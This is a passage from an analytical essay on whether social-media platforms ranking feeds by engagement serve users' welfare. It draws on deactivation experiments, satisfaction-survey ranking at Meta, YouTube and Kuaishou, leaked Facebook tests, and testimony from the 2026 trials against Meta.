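These prices are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Kleinberg's argument. People named them for a whole month, in a survey rather than while scrolling, so they seem to reflect a decision by the reflective self, whose preferences the model treats as the user's real ones. At the point where engagement peaks in the table, the reflective self gets nothing from the platform and would give it up for free. Either Facebook was well short of that point in 2018, or its users misjudged what they were getting from it. The 14% drop suggests some misjudgment, but not enough to explain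 most of the price.

The prices have problems too. People who leave alone miss birthdays and group conversations that their friends still have on Facebook, so they might accept much less money if everyone left together. Participants who learned they would receive $102 also raised their price for the following month, apparently in part because the number had stuck in their minds. Allcott and colleagues leave open whether the survey answers or the prices are the better guide to welfare. An executive who read the study could have doubted in good faith that Facebook was bad for its users on balance.

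A much larger experiment found smaller effects. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. They paid some to leave for six weeks and the rest for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for the Facebook group and 0.041 for the Instagram group, though the Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the many outcomes tested. People who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved in other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it there. The experiment therefore mostly compares these platforms with their rivals, which may rank by engagement too.

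### How long can ignorance last?

The platform in Kleinberg's model has only behavioral data, but a real firm can also ask its users what they want. Kleinberg and his co-authors suggest asking people how much time they want to spend and comparing the answer with how much they actually spend. In the third row of the table, users would want two items but consume five. A firm can also survey people after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises and then falls as sessions get longer, the content is probably valuable but too moreish.

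The firm may not need a survey, because it can count how many people visit. Suppose users' alternatives differ, so that W is spread evenly between 0.5 and 2.5, while v stays at 3 and q at 0.5. As p rises from 0 to 0.75, the average visitor's session still grows from 2 items to 5. But the share of people who visit on a given day falls from 100% to 35%, and viewing per person, including those who stay away, falls from 2 items to 1.75. A firm that tracks daily active users should notice the drop in visits. YouTube's move from clicks to watch time and Facebook's long holdout suggest that large platforms learn about such errors.

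But fixing the error wouldn't necessarily close the gap. In the same example, viewing per person peaks at 2.4 items when p is about 0.29. Everyone still visits at that point, but they are all worse off than at p = 0. A firm with perfect data on visits and viewing time could settle on that ranking without seeing that it made users worse off. If the firm kept the ranking after learning this from a user survey, it would be doing so knowingly.

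Patience might narrow the gap. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes and Kanoria, 2024) models a platform that learns users' tastes from their choices and never measures their utility. The platform serves users better by first showing them a mix of popular and niche items. If it values the future almost as much as the present, it can come close to maximizing both utility and engagement. This weakens the excuse that no better measure exists, at least for a firm that can wait.

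### Declining to look

A firm may also avoid finding out because it expects an unwelcome answer. American school districts suing Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, accuse it of something close to this. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), their lawyers cite internal documents on a study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The lawyers allege that Meta then called off further work and blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company, although a staff researcher insisted the effect on social comparison was real.

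Meta says the study was a pilot, meant to test whether researchers could get around participants' expectations, and that it failed. In a statement quoted in Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025), its spokesman said that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. In the 2018 experiment, Allcott and colleagues found similar effects whether or not participants thought the researchers wanted to make Facebook look bad. That makes it less likely that people were just trying to please the researchers, but they may still have felt better because they expected to, so Meta's objection has some force.

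A failed pilot is normally a reason to design a better study, and Meta did take part in one. Its researchers worked on the 2020 deactivation experiment under terms that gave the outside academics the final say over the text and barred Meta from blocking publication. A company determined not to know would be unlikely to accept those terms, although the experiment was mainly about politics and measured emotional state as a secondary outcome. The quoted researcher evidently believed the Mercury result. It is harder to tell whether anyone with power over the ranking believed it, and the underlying documents weren't public when the allegations appeared.

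A cheap test is generally worth running if its result might change what the firm does. Managers who turn one down may already be confident of the answer, or they may intend to keep the ranking whatever the result. In the second case, it makes sense to say they chose the proxy, even though they don't know how far it departs from user value. But managers who would act on bad news might also decline the test for fear of creating a damaging document.

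Reminders to take a break are an easy test to run. In Kleinberg's model, a reminder gives the reflective self a chance to leave but makes little difference to people who still want to watch, so if many users leave when they see one, the content is probably moreish. Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, reports a former Meta data scientist's testimony that the company rejected a proposal to turn on Instagram's reminder by default because of concerns about core metrics. If managers expected a reminder to lower usage noticeably, they presumably suspected that many users would stop once prompted to think about whether to continue. They may also have worried that the interruptions would annoy people who were enjoying themselves. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, objected in court to the emphasis on how few young people used the feature, according to Associated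 Press' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026). Low use of an optional setting is ambiguous, since people may not want it or may not know it exists. Turning it on by default for a random group would have helped separate those explanations.

Meta still claims to be uncertain about how harmful heavy use is. In Tennessee's trial against the company, a Meta safety executive testified that she couldn't "rule out" addiction to Instagram but saw no evidence of anything beyond "problematic use" (Law360, *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*). A former Facebook safety executive testified that Meta's definition of problematic use is deficient and lacks data (Law360, *Meta's View Of 'Problematic Use' Has Holes, Ex-Exec Testifies*). If the former executive is right, the missing evidence is a poor defense, because Meta was better placed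 than anyone else to collect it.

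## What happens when platforms rank by satisfaction or quality instead?

A firm can survey people to learn whether its ranking serves them, and it can also use their answers, or quality scores, in the ranking itself. Several large platforms have tried both signals, and some of their experiments are now public.

### What ranking by engagement achieves

The usual comparison is with a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users to such feeds during the 2020 American election campaign. Cunningham and colleagues report that time spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the following three months. Older tests also found drops in use. In a 2018 Facebook experiment, time spent was down 3% after ten days and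 still falling when the test ended. A group of users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

A firm that sells advertising can't ignore the loss of a fifth of its users' time. But we can't attribute the whole gap to engagement predictions, because the standard feeds also included quality filters and many other adjustments. The experiments also changed only what participants saw, while their friends and the people they followed kept posting for an audience with ranked feeds.

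The chronological feeds did not offer better material either. The share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, probably in part because the standard feeds had been filtering such sources. Political content also increased on both platforms, although uncivil content decreased on Facebook. A firm could reasonably conclude from these results that it should rank its feed, but finding out whether engagement is the best thing to rank by requires comparing two ranked feeds.

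### Quality can take months to pay

In 2012, YouTube stopped maximizing clicks and began maximizing a combination of clicks and watch time. By its own account, clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run. Its engineers later wrote, in a paper that Cunningham quotes, that ranking by clicks often promoted deceptive videos that people didn't finish. Watch time is still a form of engagement, though. In Kleinberg's model of the two selves, people also watch longer when a video is merely harder to stop watching, so adding watch time gave YouTube a better proxy for satisfaction but not a measure of it.

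YouTube went further with tabloid-style videos, ranking them lower based on a judgement about the videos themselves. After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5%. By three months it had recovered and was higher than in the holdout group, according to a YouTube executive's account in a 2017 book.

Facebook ran a similar experiment in reverse and gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality adjustments. Removing the penalties for clickbait and for "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to carry advertising, made the most difference. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more items, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

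Based on a launch test of one or two weeks, YouTube would have restored the tabloid videos and Facebook would have dropped its filters, each mistakenly believing that it was giving people what they wanted. These are the best public examples of how a firm could keep a mistaken proxy despite testing it diligently. But both companies also found the mistake, years ago, through experiments they had strong commercial reasons to run. The evidence is secondhand, from an executive's recollection in one case and from a leaked document and a journalist's book in the other, and the size of Facebook's two-year loss isn't public.

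Readers presumably need time to learn that a feed's headlines disappoint them. Creators also respond slowly, and a holdout can't detect their response. Cunningham believes Facebook drove good creators to other platforms by letting copied posts spread. If so, the filters were worth more than the experiment suggests.

Retention and time spent can also move in opposite directions. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) worked with a Chinese video platform whose ranking model treated every click as a sign of interest. They changed the model to count a click in full only if the person then watched a larger share of the video than they usually did, and to treat other clicks as weak signs of interest or as rejections.

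In 2024, they ran four seven-day tests, each with 80,000 users on the changed ranking. The share of users who returned the next day rose in all four, by 0.15% to 0.67% on average. Time on the platform fell by 1.2% to 1.8% in three of them and hardly changed in the fourth. The daily changes in retention ranged from −1.8% to +2.7%, so no single test is convincing, though it helps that all four averages were positive. If the effect is real, this platform has to choose between slightly better retention and slightly longer viewing, like the invented app with rankings A and B.

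### Low-quality and sensitive content

Clickbait and tabloid videos are easy cases for a firm, because demoting them eventually helps the firm too. Cunningham distinguishes this kind of low-quality content, which also includes spam, scams and misleading headlines, from sensitive content, such as nudity, abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics. Both tend to attract a lot of engagement, but retention often rises when platforms demote low-quality content and often falls when they demote sensitive content.

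Low-quality content disappoints people after they click, but someone who opens a partisan attack on a politician they dislike may get what the headline promised. Misinformation may disappoint people because it is false, or satisfy them because it often tells them what they already believe about politics or vaccines.

A small statistical model in Cunningham's appendix makes the difference more precise. Suppose each item has a score for engagement, a score for quality and a "retentiveness", which is how much seeing the item makes the user come back. A platform can't observe retentiveness directly and has to predict it from the other two. If all three are normally distributed with the same spread, the best weights are

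weight on quality = (ρ_q − γ × ρ_e) / (1 − γ²)

weight on engagement = (ρ_e − γ × ρ_q) / (1 − γ²)

Here ρ_q and ρ_e are the correlations of quality and engagement with retentiveness, and γ is the correlation between quality and engagement.

In a hypothetical example, engagement has a correlation of 0.3 with retentiveness and quality has a correlation of 0.1. If more engaging items tend to be worse, with γ = −0.3, the best weights are 0.36 for engagement and 0.21 for quality. The weight on quality is more than half the weight on engagement, even though its correlation with retentiveness is a third as large, because ranking by engagement alone places clickbait too high and the quality term corrects for that.

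The same formula applies to sensitivity, but γ is positive because more engaging items tend to be more sensitive. With γ = 0.3 and a correlation of 0.1 between sensitivity and retentiveness, the best weight on sensitivity is 0.01. Engagement already reflects nearly everything sensitivity could add to the prediction, so the firm would gain or lose almost nothing by adjusting for sensitivity. If the correlation with retentiveness is 0.2, the best weight is 0.12. A firm that cared only about retention would then rank sensitive posts higher, and would lose users by demoting them.

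Cunningham's summary table lists the correlation between sensitivity and retentiveness as zero. If it were exactly zero, a small penalty on sensitive content would help retention in this model. That contradicts the experiments he describes, so the zero is probably a simplification. He gives few public numbers for sensitive content. He cites an academic experiment in which filtering out the most toxic 7% of Facebook content cut the amount people consumed by 20%, but he finds its results odd. He estimates that sensitive content typically changes retention by 0.1% or less.

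The direction of the effect matters for the two explanations, even if the effect is small. If a platform corrected every error about its own long-run interest, its users would see less clickbait and spam, but about as much abuse and partisan anger as before, and possibly more. To reduce the abuse and anger, the platform would need some other reason, such as pressure from advertisers or its managers' scruples.

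### Asking about one video at a time

A quality score is the same for every viewer. To find out what a particular person thinks of an item, a platform has to ask, and few people answer. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and people respond to fewer than 2% of those questions (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). That is at most one answer per 10,000 views.

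If a ranking model learned from clicks and survey answers together, the answers would barely affect it. Li and his colleagues therefore trained a separate part of the model on the answers. This part learns from pairs of videos, one that satisfied a user and one that didn't, and then shifts the main ranking towards the same preferences. They adapted the method from direct preference optimization, which some developers use to train language models.

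In *Retentive Relevance* (2025), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked people on a large social media platform how likely they were to return "to view more posts like this". They showed the question right after a recommended video, even if the person had skipped it. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. They asked other users one of two older questions, either whether the video was worth their time or how well it matched their interests.

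Bakhshi and her colleagues then tried to predict who would watch recommended videos again the next day. A model based on people's past activity, their demographics and what they had just watched was right 78% of the time. Adding answers to the new question raised this to 83%, while adding answers to either of the older questions made no significant difference. For people with little recorded activity, the new question raised accuracy from 73% to 76%.

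To use the question in ranking, they trained another model to estimate the probability that a given user would answer "likely" or "very likely" about a given video. A video with a probability above 0.76 gets a fixed boost, and one below 0.38 gets a penalty that grows as the probability falls. The ranking of videos in between doesn't change.

In January 2026, Meta described a similar system for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, based on the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Meta's earlier rules for guessing people's interests had been poor. When they identified a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. With the new model, the figure was 63.2%. All three systems did well in live tests:

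| System | Test | Change in use | Change in users' feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retentive Relevance | 14 days | Sessions per user +0.03%, likes +0.17% | "Not interested" clicks −2.6%, reported content −1.4% |
| Facebook Reels | Over 10 million users | Total engagement +5.2% | High survey ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.8% |
| Kuaishou, in two parts of the app | 7 days | Watch time +0.56% and +0.46% | "Satisfied" answers +0.9% and +0.5%, "dissatisfied" −0.7% and −1.1% |

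Users reported that the feeds improved, and they used them more. Where the firm published a figure, the improvement in retention was tiny. It was 0.03%, or one extra session in about 3,300, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.004% to 0.056%. The experiments also lasted only one or two weeks, which is less time than the effect of YouTube's tabloid demotion took to change sign. The 2025 abstract of *Retentive Relevance* presents the question as a way to capture "long-term user satisfaction and retention". The abstract of the version published in 2026 refers instead to "short-horizon retention outcomes", which fits a 14-day experiment better.

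The gains in survey ratings at Facebook and Kuaishou are less impressive than they look, because each company trained its model on the same kind of survey it then used to judge the result. The drop in reports and "not interested" clicks in the Retentive Relevance test is better evidence, because Bakhshi and her colleagues didn't train their model to predict either, although it did use signs of negative feedback as inputs.

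Meta's two results are also hard to reconcile. Answers about interests didn't help predict who would return, yet Meta says that ranking Reels by predicted answers to nearly the same question improved retention. The first test measured whether answers predict return, and the second measured whether ranking by them changes it. A person's opinion of one video may not help much in predicting whether they will return tomorrow, but seeing hundreds of better-chosen videos could still make them more likely to return. Likewise, if a question predicts return well, ranking by its predicted answers won't necessarily make people return.

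In a 2017 experiment on the film site MovieLens, Zhao, Harper and colleagues randomly assigned 1,508 users to six recommendation systems (*Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, 2018). One system learned directly from whether users came back within a week. Its users didn't return more often than users of a system that predicted star ratings, and they tended to find their recommendations less accurate and less attractive.

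Zhao and his colleagues also compared the ratings-based system with one that predicted actions, such as clicking on a film or adding it to a wishlist. The action-based system raised the rate of positive actions on front-page recommendations from 7.4% to 14.7% of page views, and the rate of negative actions, such as low ratings, from 2.0% to 5.2%. People browsed many more pages of suggestions with it, and in this experiment heavy browsers tended to be less satisfied. Overall satisfaction was about the same under both systems, but the survey had only around 60 answers per system, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

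### Comparing a feed with what people say they want

Outsiders can test a ranking against users' stated wishes without the platform's cooperation. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one.

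Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets picked by the engagement ranking, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political picks 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed. They also judged the people who wrote those political picks to be much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking. Milli and colleagues therefore found that usage conflicted with stated preference, but mainly in politics. For tweets in general, engagement was a fair guide to what people said they wanted.

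They then simulated an alternative feed by keeping the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of roughly twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because people had rejected tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. A variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility did better, and didn't increase the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

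Nobody used these feeds, so we can't tell from the audit whether people would have come back to them. Each feed was also drawn from only twenty tweets, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had already selected, whereas Twitter could have chosen from thousands. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggests where the conflict comes from. In autumn 2024, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, and compared the answers with the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the "For You" feed promoted from among those posts correlated negatively with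 the users' own, at −0.15 on average.

The posts people liked and reposted generally fit their values. Their replies fit much less well, with a correlation of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans, presumably because people often reply to argue. X's ranking gives a predicted reply several times the weight of a predicted like, so it may be relying most on the weakest indicator of what people value. If so, X could fix the problem by changing the weights while still ranking by engagement.

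But only about 65 of the 961 reactions that Epstein and colleagues could analyse (6.8%) were replies. In a replication, the feed's match with Republicans' values was slightly positive, though it remained negative for Democrats. People may also want to see views they reject, so they may like a feed that doesn't match their values.

### Why overall satisfaction barely moves

Users' opinions of single posts only partly show whether they are glad to have the product in their lives, which matters more. Platforms also ask users how satisfied they are overall, but ranking changes seldom alter the answers detectably. In 2018, Facebook rebuilt its feed around "meaningful social interactions", a score that rewarded comments and exchanges between people. According to leaked documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the share of users reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. In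 a survey of 100,000 people, Facebook found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and those who had gone without it for six months.

Part of the difficulty is detecting small effects. Participants at the workshop agreed that ranking changes typically shift broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, a firm needs about 6,300 answers from each group in an experiment, and for an effect of 0.01 it needs about 157,000. A firm that makes hundreds of changes a year could hardly collect that many answers for each one. A Facebook document from 2020 describes such measures as "often too noisy" for everyday product decisions.

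But the effects do seem to be small. If half of Facebook's 100,000 respondents were in each group, the survey could have detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations. In both deactivation experiments, even leaving Facebook improved well-being by less than 0.1 standard deviations, and reordering the posts would presumably do less.

An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, a 1% change across all users could be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Diet videos, for example, may be harmless to most viewers but bad for someone with an eating disorder. This is why narrower questions work better. One platform at the workshop could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but found it very hard to raise teenagers' general well-being. When Instagram tested hiding the number of likes, people reported 2% less negative social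 comparison and no change in well-being.

Satisfaction with the whole product is close to what firms want to know, but it can't guide weekly decisions. Users' answers about individual items can, but they depend heavily on which question the firm asks.

### Who chooses the question?

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can change the answers. Workshop participants had often found large differences between asking people whether a post made them angry and asking whether it would make other people angry. The same was true of "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Platforms therefore try several versions and keep the one that works best by their own criteria.

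Some firms have chosen survey questions whose answers agree with quality measures they already had. According to Cunningham, former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation. The survey then partly serves to present the firm's own judgement as its users', since the firm can cite their answers when it demotes posts it had already decided were bad. The results can still be useful. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether it expected users to call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

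Other firms pick the survey question that best predicts return visits, as Bakhshi and her colleagues did. Of the three questions they compared, the one about whether a video was worth people's time comes closest to asking about users' welfare. It didn't improve the prediction of who would come back, so a firm that selects questions by retention would discard it. The question they kept asks people whether they will return, so its link to return visits is unsurprising.

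Someone who regrets every evening they spend on an app can still honestly answer that they are "very likely" to return. If the platform ranks by that answer, both measured satisfaction and retention improve while the regret goes unrecorded. The firm can't use either measure to check the other, because it chose the satisfaction measure for its agreement with retention. To learn whether users are better off, it would have to keep asking a question whose answers might conflict with the retention figures, and look at those answers even when the usage figures are good.

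Bakhshi and her colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between people's answers about whether they expected to return and whether the videos were worthwhile. (The printed confidence interval, 0.71 to 0.75, doesn't contain that figure, so at least one of the numbers is wrong.) A correlation of that size is somewhat reassuring, because it means that people who expect to return usually consider the videos worthwhile. But the two answers can still differ in many cases, and those are the cases that would reveal a conflict between firm and user.

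The public record has a similar bias. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using survey answers in ranking helps retention, although several platforms told them privately that at least one of their survey models correlated with retention. Other surveys had not, and the platforms haven't published those results. The reports from Meta and Kuaishou have since filled part of the gap, but employees wrote them about systems that the companies decided to keep. A company would be less likely to keep a ranking that pleased users but lowered usage, or to publish a paper about it. The public has learned of such cases mainly through leaks, as with Facebook's tests of demoting posts that users considered "bad for the world".

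## What have firms done when the better measure cost them usage?

Companies rarely publish an experiment in which a new ranking worked as they had hoped but made people open the app less often. The clearest public example comes from Facebook, whose employees told reporters about it. Lawsuits have since revealed more about what Meta's executives wanted and what their staff told them.

### Facebook's "bad for the world" tests

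*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes experiments whose results Facebook engineers and data scientists posted on the company's internal network in November 2020. The team had asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. The team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and ranked those posts lower.

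In early tests, people saw fewer objectionable posts, but they also opened Facebook less often. Facebook counts these visits as "sessions", and its executives watch the number closely. In its summary, the team called the results good except for the decrease in sessions, which had "motivated us to try a different approach". In a second experiment, the team demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds, but neither sessions nor time spent fell. Facebook approved this version.

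A weaker demotion applied to many posts can leave the most engaging ones about where they were. In the invented feed from the first section, a provocative claim scored 0.34 and a friend's holiday photo scored 0.16. Cutting the claim's score by three quarters would put it at 0.085, below the photo, but cutting it by half would leave it at 0.17, still in first place.

Facebook's spokesman, Joe Osborne, replied that the company never changes the feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent. That may be true, but the effect on sessions could still have been decisive even if Facebook considered other factors. Osborne also said that the people who had talked to the reporters had no authority over decisions, which is a stronger objection because the article doesn't identify who approved the weaker version or what that person had read. But several employees complained that they often had to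 show that a fix for misinformation wouldn't hurt growth or anger powerful partisans. If so, the team had good reason to think its managers would reject a change that reduced sessions.

A defender of the decision could argue that the drop showed what users wanted, since people presumably visit less when a feed is less worth visiting. The team evidently disagreed, but its survey question was about a post's effect on the world, not on the reader. Someone can enjoy a furious post about the other party, come back for more and still think such posts are bad for the country. The tests therefore compared usage with users' judgments of harm to society, and only indirectly with what each user got out of Facebook.

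Roose and colleagues don't report how long the tests ran or how far sessions fell. If the tests were short, sessions might have recovered later, as watch time did after YouTube demoted tabloid videos. A recovery seems less likely here, because posts that people call bad for the world probably include a lot of hateful and partisan material, and Cunningham's evidence suggests that demoting such material tends to lower retention.

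Facebook also rejected or limited such changes for reasons other than lost usage. Its employees had built a tool to notify users who had interacted with false news. According to two people familiar with the discussions, policy executives vetoed it because the notices would have gone disproportionately to people who shared stories from right-wing sites. Another tool demoted posts that provoked many hateful comments. Facebook used it only in groups, reportedly after its policy team found that applying it to pages would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, disputed both accounts, saying that the first tool had worked less well than hoped and that the second would have let people sabotage a page by posting toxic comments on it.

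### When Facebook accepted less usage

Facebook has also given up usage on purpose. In January 2018, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that recent changes, including showing fewer viral videos, had cut the time people spent on Facebook by roughly 50 million hours a day, or around two minutes for each of its about 1.4 billion daily users. He had warned that the new ranking built around "meaningful social interactions" would probably lower time spent, but said he expected it to help the business in the long run.

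A company that simply maximized minutes wouldn't have done this. But Zuckerberg's explanation makes the decision look similar to Google's choice to show fewer ads on phones, where Google gave up something in the short term because it expected to gain later. Facebook was also under heavy public criticism after the 2016 election, and a visible sacrifice may have helped ease that criticism. We can't tell from the announcement how much each motive mattered.

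Facebook's 2018 and 2020 decisions both fit Cunningham's account of executives who value retention above engagement. The company accepted a loss of time spent in 2018 but refused to accept a loss of sessions in 2020. A company that values retention more will give up minutes to gain visits, but is reluctant to lose visits.

Facebook made another change in the days after the November 2020 presidential election, when employees showed Zuckerberg that false claims about the vote were spreading widely. He agreed to give more weight to "news ecosystem quality", a secret score Facebook assigns to publishers that normally has little effect on the feed. Mainstream outlets became more visible and hyperpartisan pages less so. Some employees wanted to keep the change, although its effect on time spent was unclear. Rosen said Facebook had never planned to make it permanent.

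For news, at least, this weakens the defence that Facebook had no better measure. The score already existed, and the chief executive could increase its weight within days. The change came when a disputed election made it riskier to leave the feed alone. Still, the score rated whole publishers rather than individual stories, and using it heavily for years would have brought constant complaints of political bias. Facebook could have sincerely doubted that it would work as a permanent measure.

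### Meta's goals for time spent

The first of this year's major trials over social media and young people began in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified as Kaley, said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child. On 18 February, her lawyer, Mark Lanier, questioned Zuckerberg about how much time Meta had wanted people to spend on its apps.

Lanier showed the jury emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed to raise time spent by double-digit percentages, according to *Zuckerberg Testifies in Youth Screen Addiction Trial*. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) also reports later "milestones" in which average daily use of Instagram rises from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026. Lanier contrasted these with Zuckerberg's statement to Congress that he didn't give the Instagram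 team goals for increasing time spent.

Zuckerberg testified that "earlier on in the company we had goals around this", but that he later decided to focus on "utility and value instead". He called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable, and said his "basic assumption" was that people do more of something if it is valuable to them. When Lanier asked whether people might also do more of something because they were addicted, Zuckerberg replied, "I think that that can be true, but I don't think that applies here."

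This is the revealed-preference assumption, and Zuckerberg, who has the most power over the product, stated it under oath. If he believes it, Meta's use of time spent is at worst a mistaken proxy. But he accepted that the assumption can fail, so he needed a reason to think it held for Instagram. Lanier confronted him with an internal document that referred to "known negative effects" of more screen time, including disrupted sleep. The published accounts don't make clear whether Zuckerberg had seen it before the trial.

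The milestones are also ambiguous. They imply a 15% rise in three years, which could be a target or only a forecast. To tell which, we would need to know whether bonuses, staffing or launch decisions depended on it.

Zuckerberg also denied that more time simply means more profit. He asked why anyone would stay with a product that gave them a bad experience, according to WYSU's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026). In Kleinberg's model of the two selves, people can keep using a product that gives them almost nothing, so continued use is weak evidence of a good experience. But Zuckerberg is right that a firm can lose money by making its users miserable, as the example with two rankings showed.

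His other argument was that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue. This year's profit is therefore a poor motive for keeping them hooked, but they may be worth much more over the decades they could stay. Two Meta documents suggest that someone at the company was thinking about long-run retention. According to one from 2018, Meta had to attract children "as tweens" if it wanted to "win big with teens". According to the other, from 2020, 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Meta's apps, although the minimum age is 13.

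Meta did restrict one feature because of possible harm. Experts it had hired said that beauty filters, some of which imitate plastic surgery, contributed to girls' body-image problems. Meta paused some of the filters, then allowed them again but stopped recommending them. Zuckerberg, citing free expression, had called removing them "paternalistic". The reports of his testimony contain no figure for how much a ban would have reduced usage.

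On 25 March, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% (Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026)). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The companies had argued that Kaley's problems began with a difficult home life and that no scientific evidence tied them to the apps' design. A judge later refused to overturn the verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)).

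### What Meta's executives were told

A second trial opened on 18 August in a federal court in Oakland. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to hook young people and misleading the public about the risks. They and 25 other states also accused it of illegally collecting children's data. Kerr (2026) reported in *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction* that the states' lawyers said Meta had covered up research showing that Instagram was addictive for teenagers.

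Their first witness was Arturo Béjar, an engineering director at Facebook until 2015, who returned as a contractor from 2019 to 2021 and helped survey teenagers about their experiences on Instagram. He testified that Meta was tracking the wrong number, prevalence, which is the share of content that broke its rules. He read the jury an email in which he had told Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, about a large gap between prevalence and what teenagers reported in the surveys (Gulf Times' *Former Meta engineer resumes testimony in landmark trial* (2026)).

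Both numbers could be accurate. As an invented example, suppose 5 in every 10,000 posts that teenagers see break the rules, and each teenager sees 500 posts a day. If those posts are spread evenly, about 83% of teenagers will see at least one in a week. A survey about that week would find that most teenagers had been exposed, even though the prevalence was only 0.05%. Posts that upset people without breaking any rule would widen the gap further.

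Béjar also emailed Zuckerberg about his concerns in October 2021. Unlike most leaked research, Béjar's emails have dates and named recipients, so they establish that two of Meta's most senior executives had received a warning, though not that they believed it. Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026) reports that Béjar thought Zuckerberg could have acted quickly: "If Mark makes something a priority, mountains move in months."

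Meta tried to block Béjar's testimony because he had deleted messages to other former employees, but the judge refused. Under cross-examination, Béjar acknowledged that Meta employs hundreds of people to work on safety, that he hadn't worked directly with Zuckerberg during his second stint and that, as a contractor, he had lacked access to some resources. His testimony is therefore good evidence of what he reported but weaker evidence of why his superiors did little about it, and his claim that Meta put profit before safety is partly an inference.

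The jury also heard recorded testimony in which Elena Davis, a Meta researcher, read from her own report. The report concluded that Meta could make Facebook less habit-forming and help people break "habits they don't want". The published accounts of her testimony don't identify which executives read the report.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified on 25 August. The states' lawyer, Jason Slothouber, asked him about messages between employees who were preparing a presentation for him on the problematic content that teenagers see. According to NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026), the employees referred to advice from Meta's lawyers to limit the data in the presentation because of Mosseri's "litigation exposure". Loupia (2026) writes in *Instagram aurait caché à son patron des données sur la sécurité* that a Meta lawyer ordered the removal of some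 data in 2023.

Mosseri said this was "news to me" (Bell's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'* (2026)). He testified that he had always told his teams he wanted to understand how things worked, and that he couldn't think of any time he had encouraged people to bring him less information (ABC News' *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial* (2026)).

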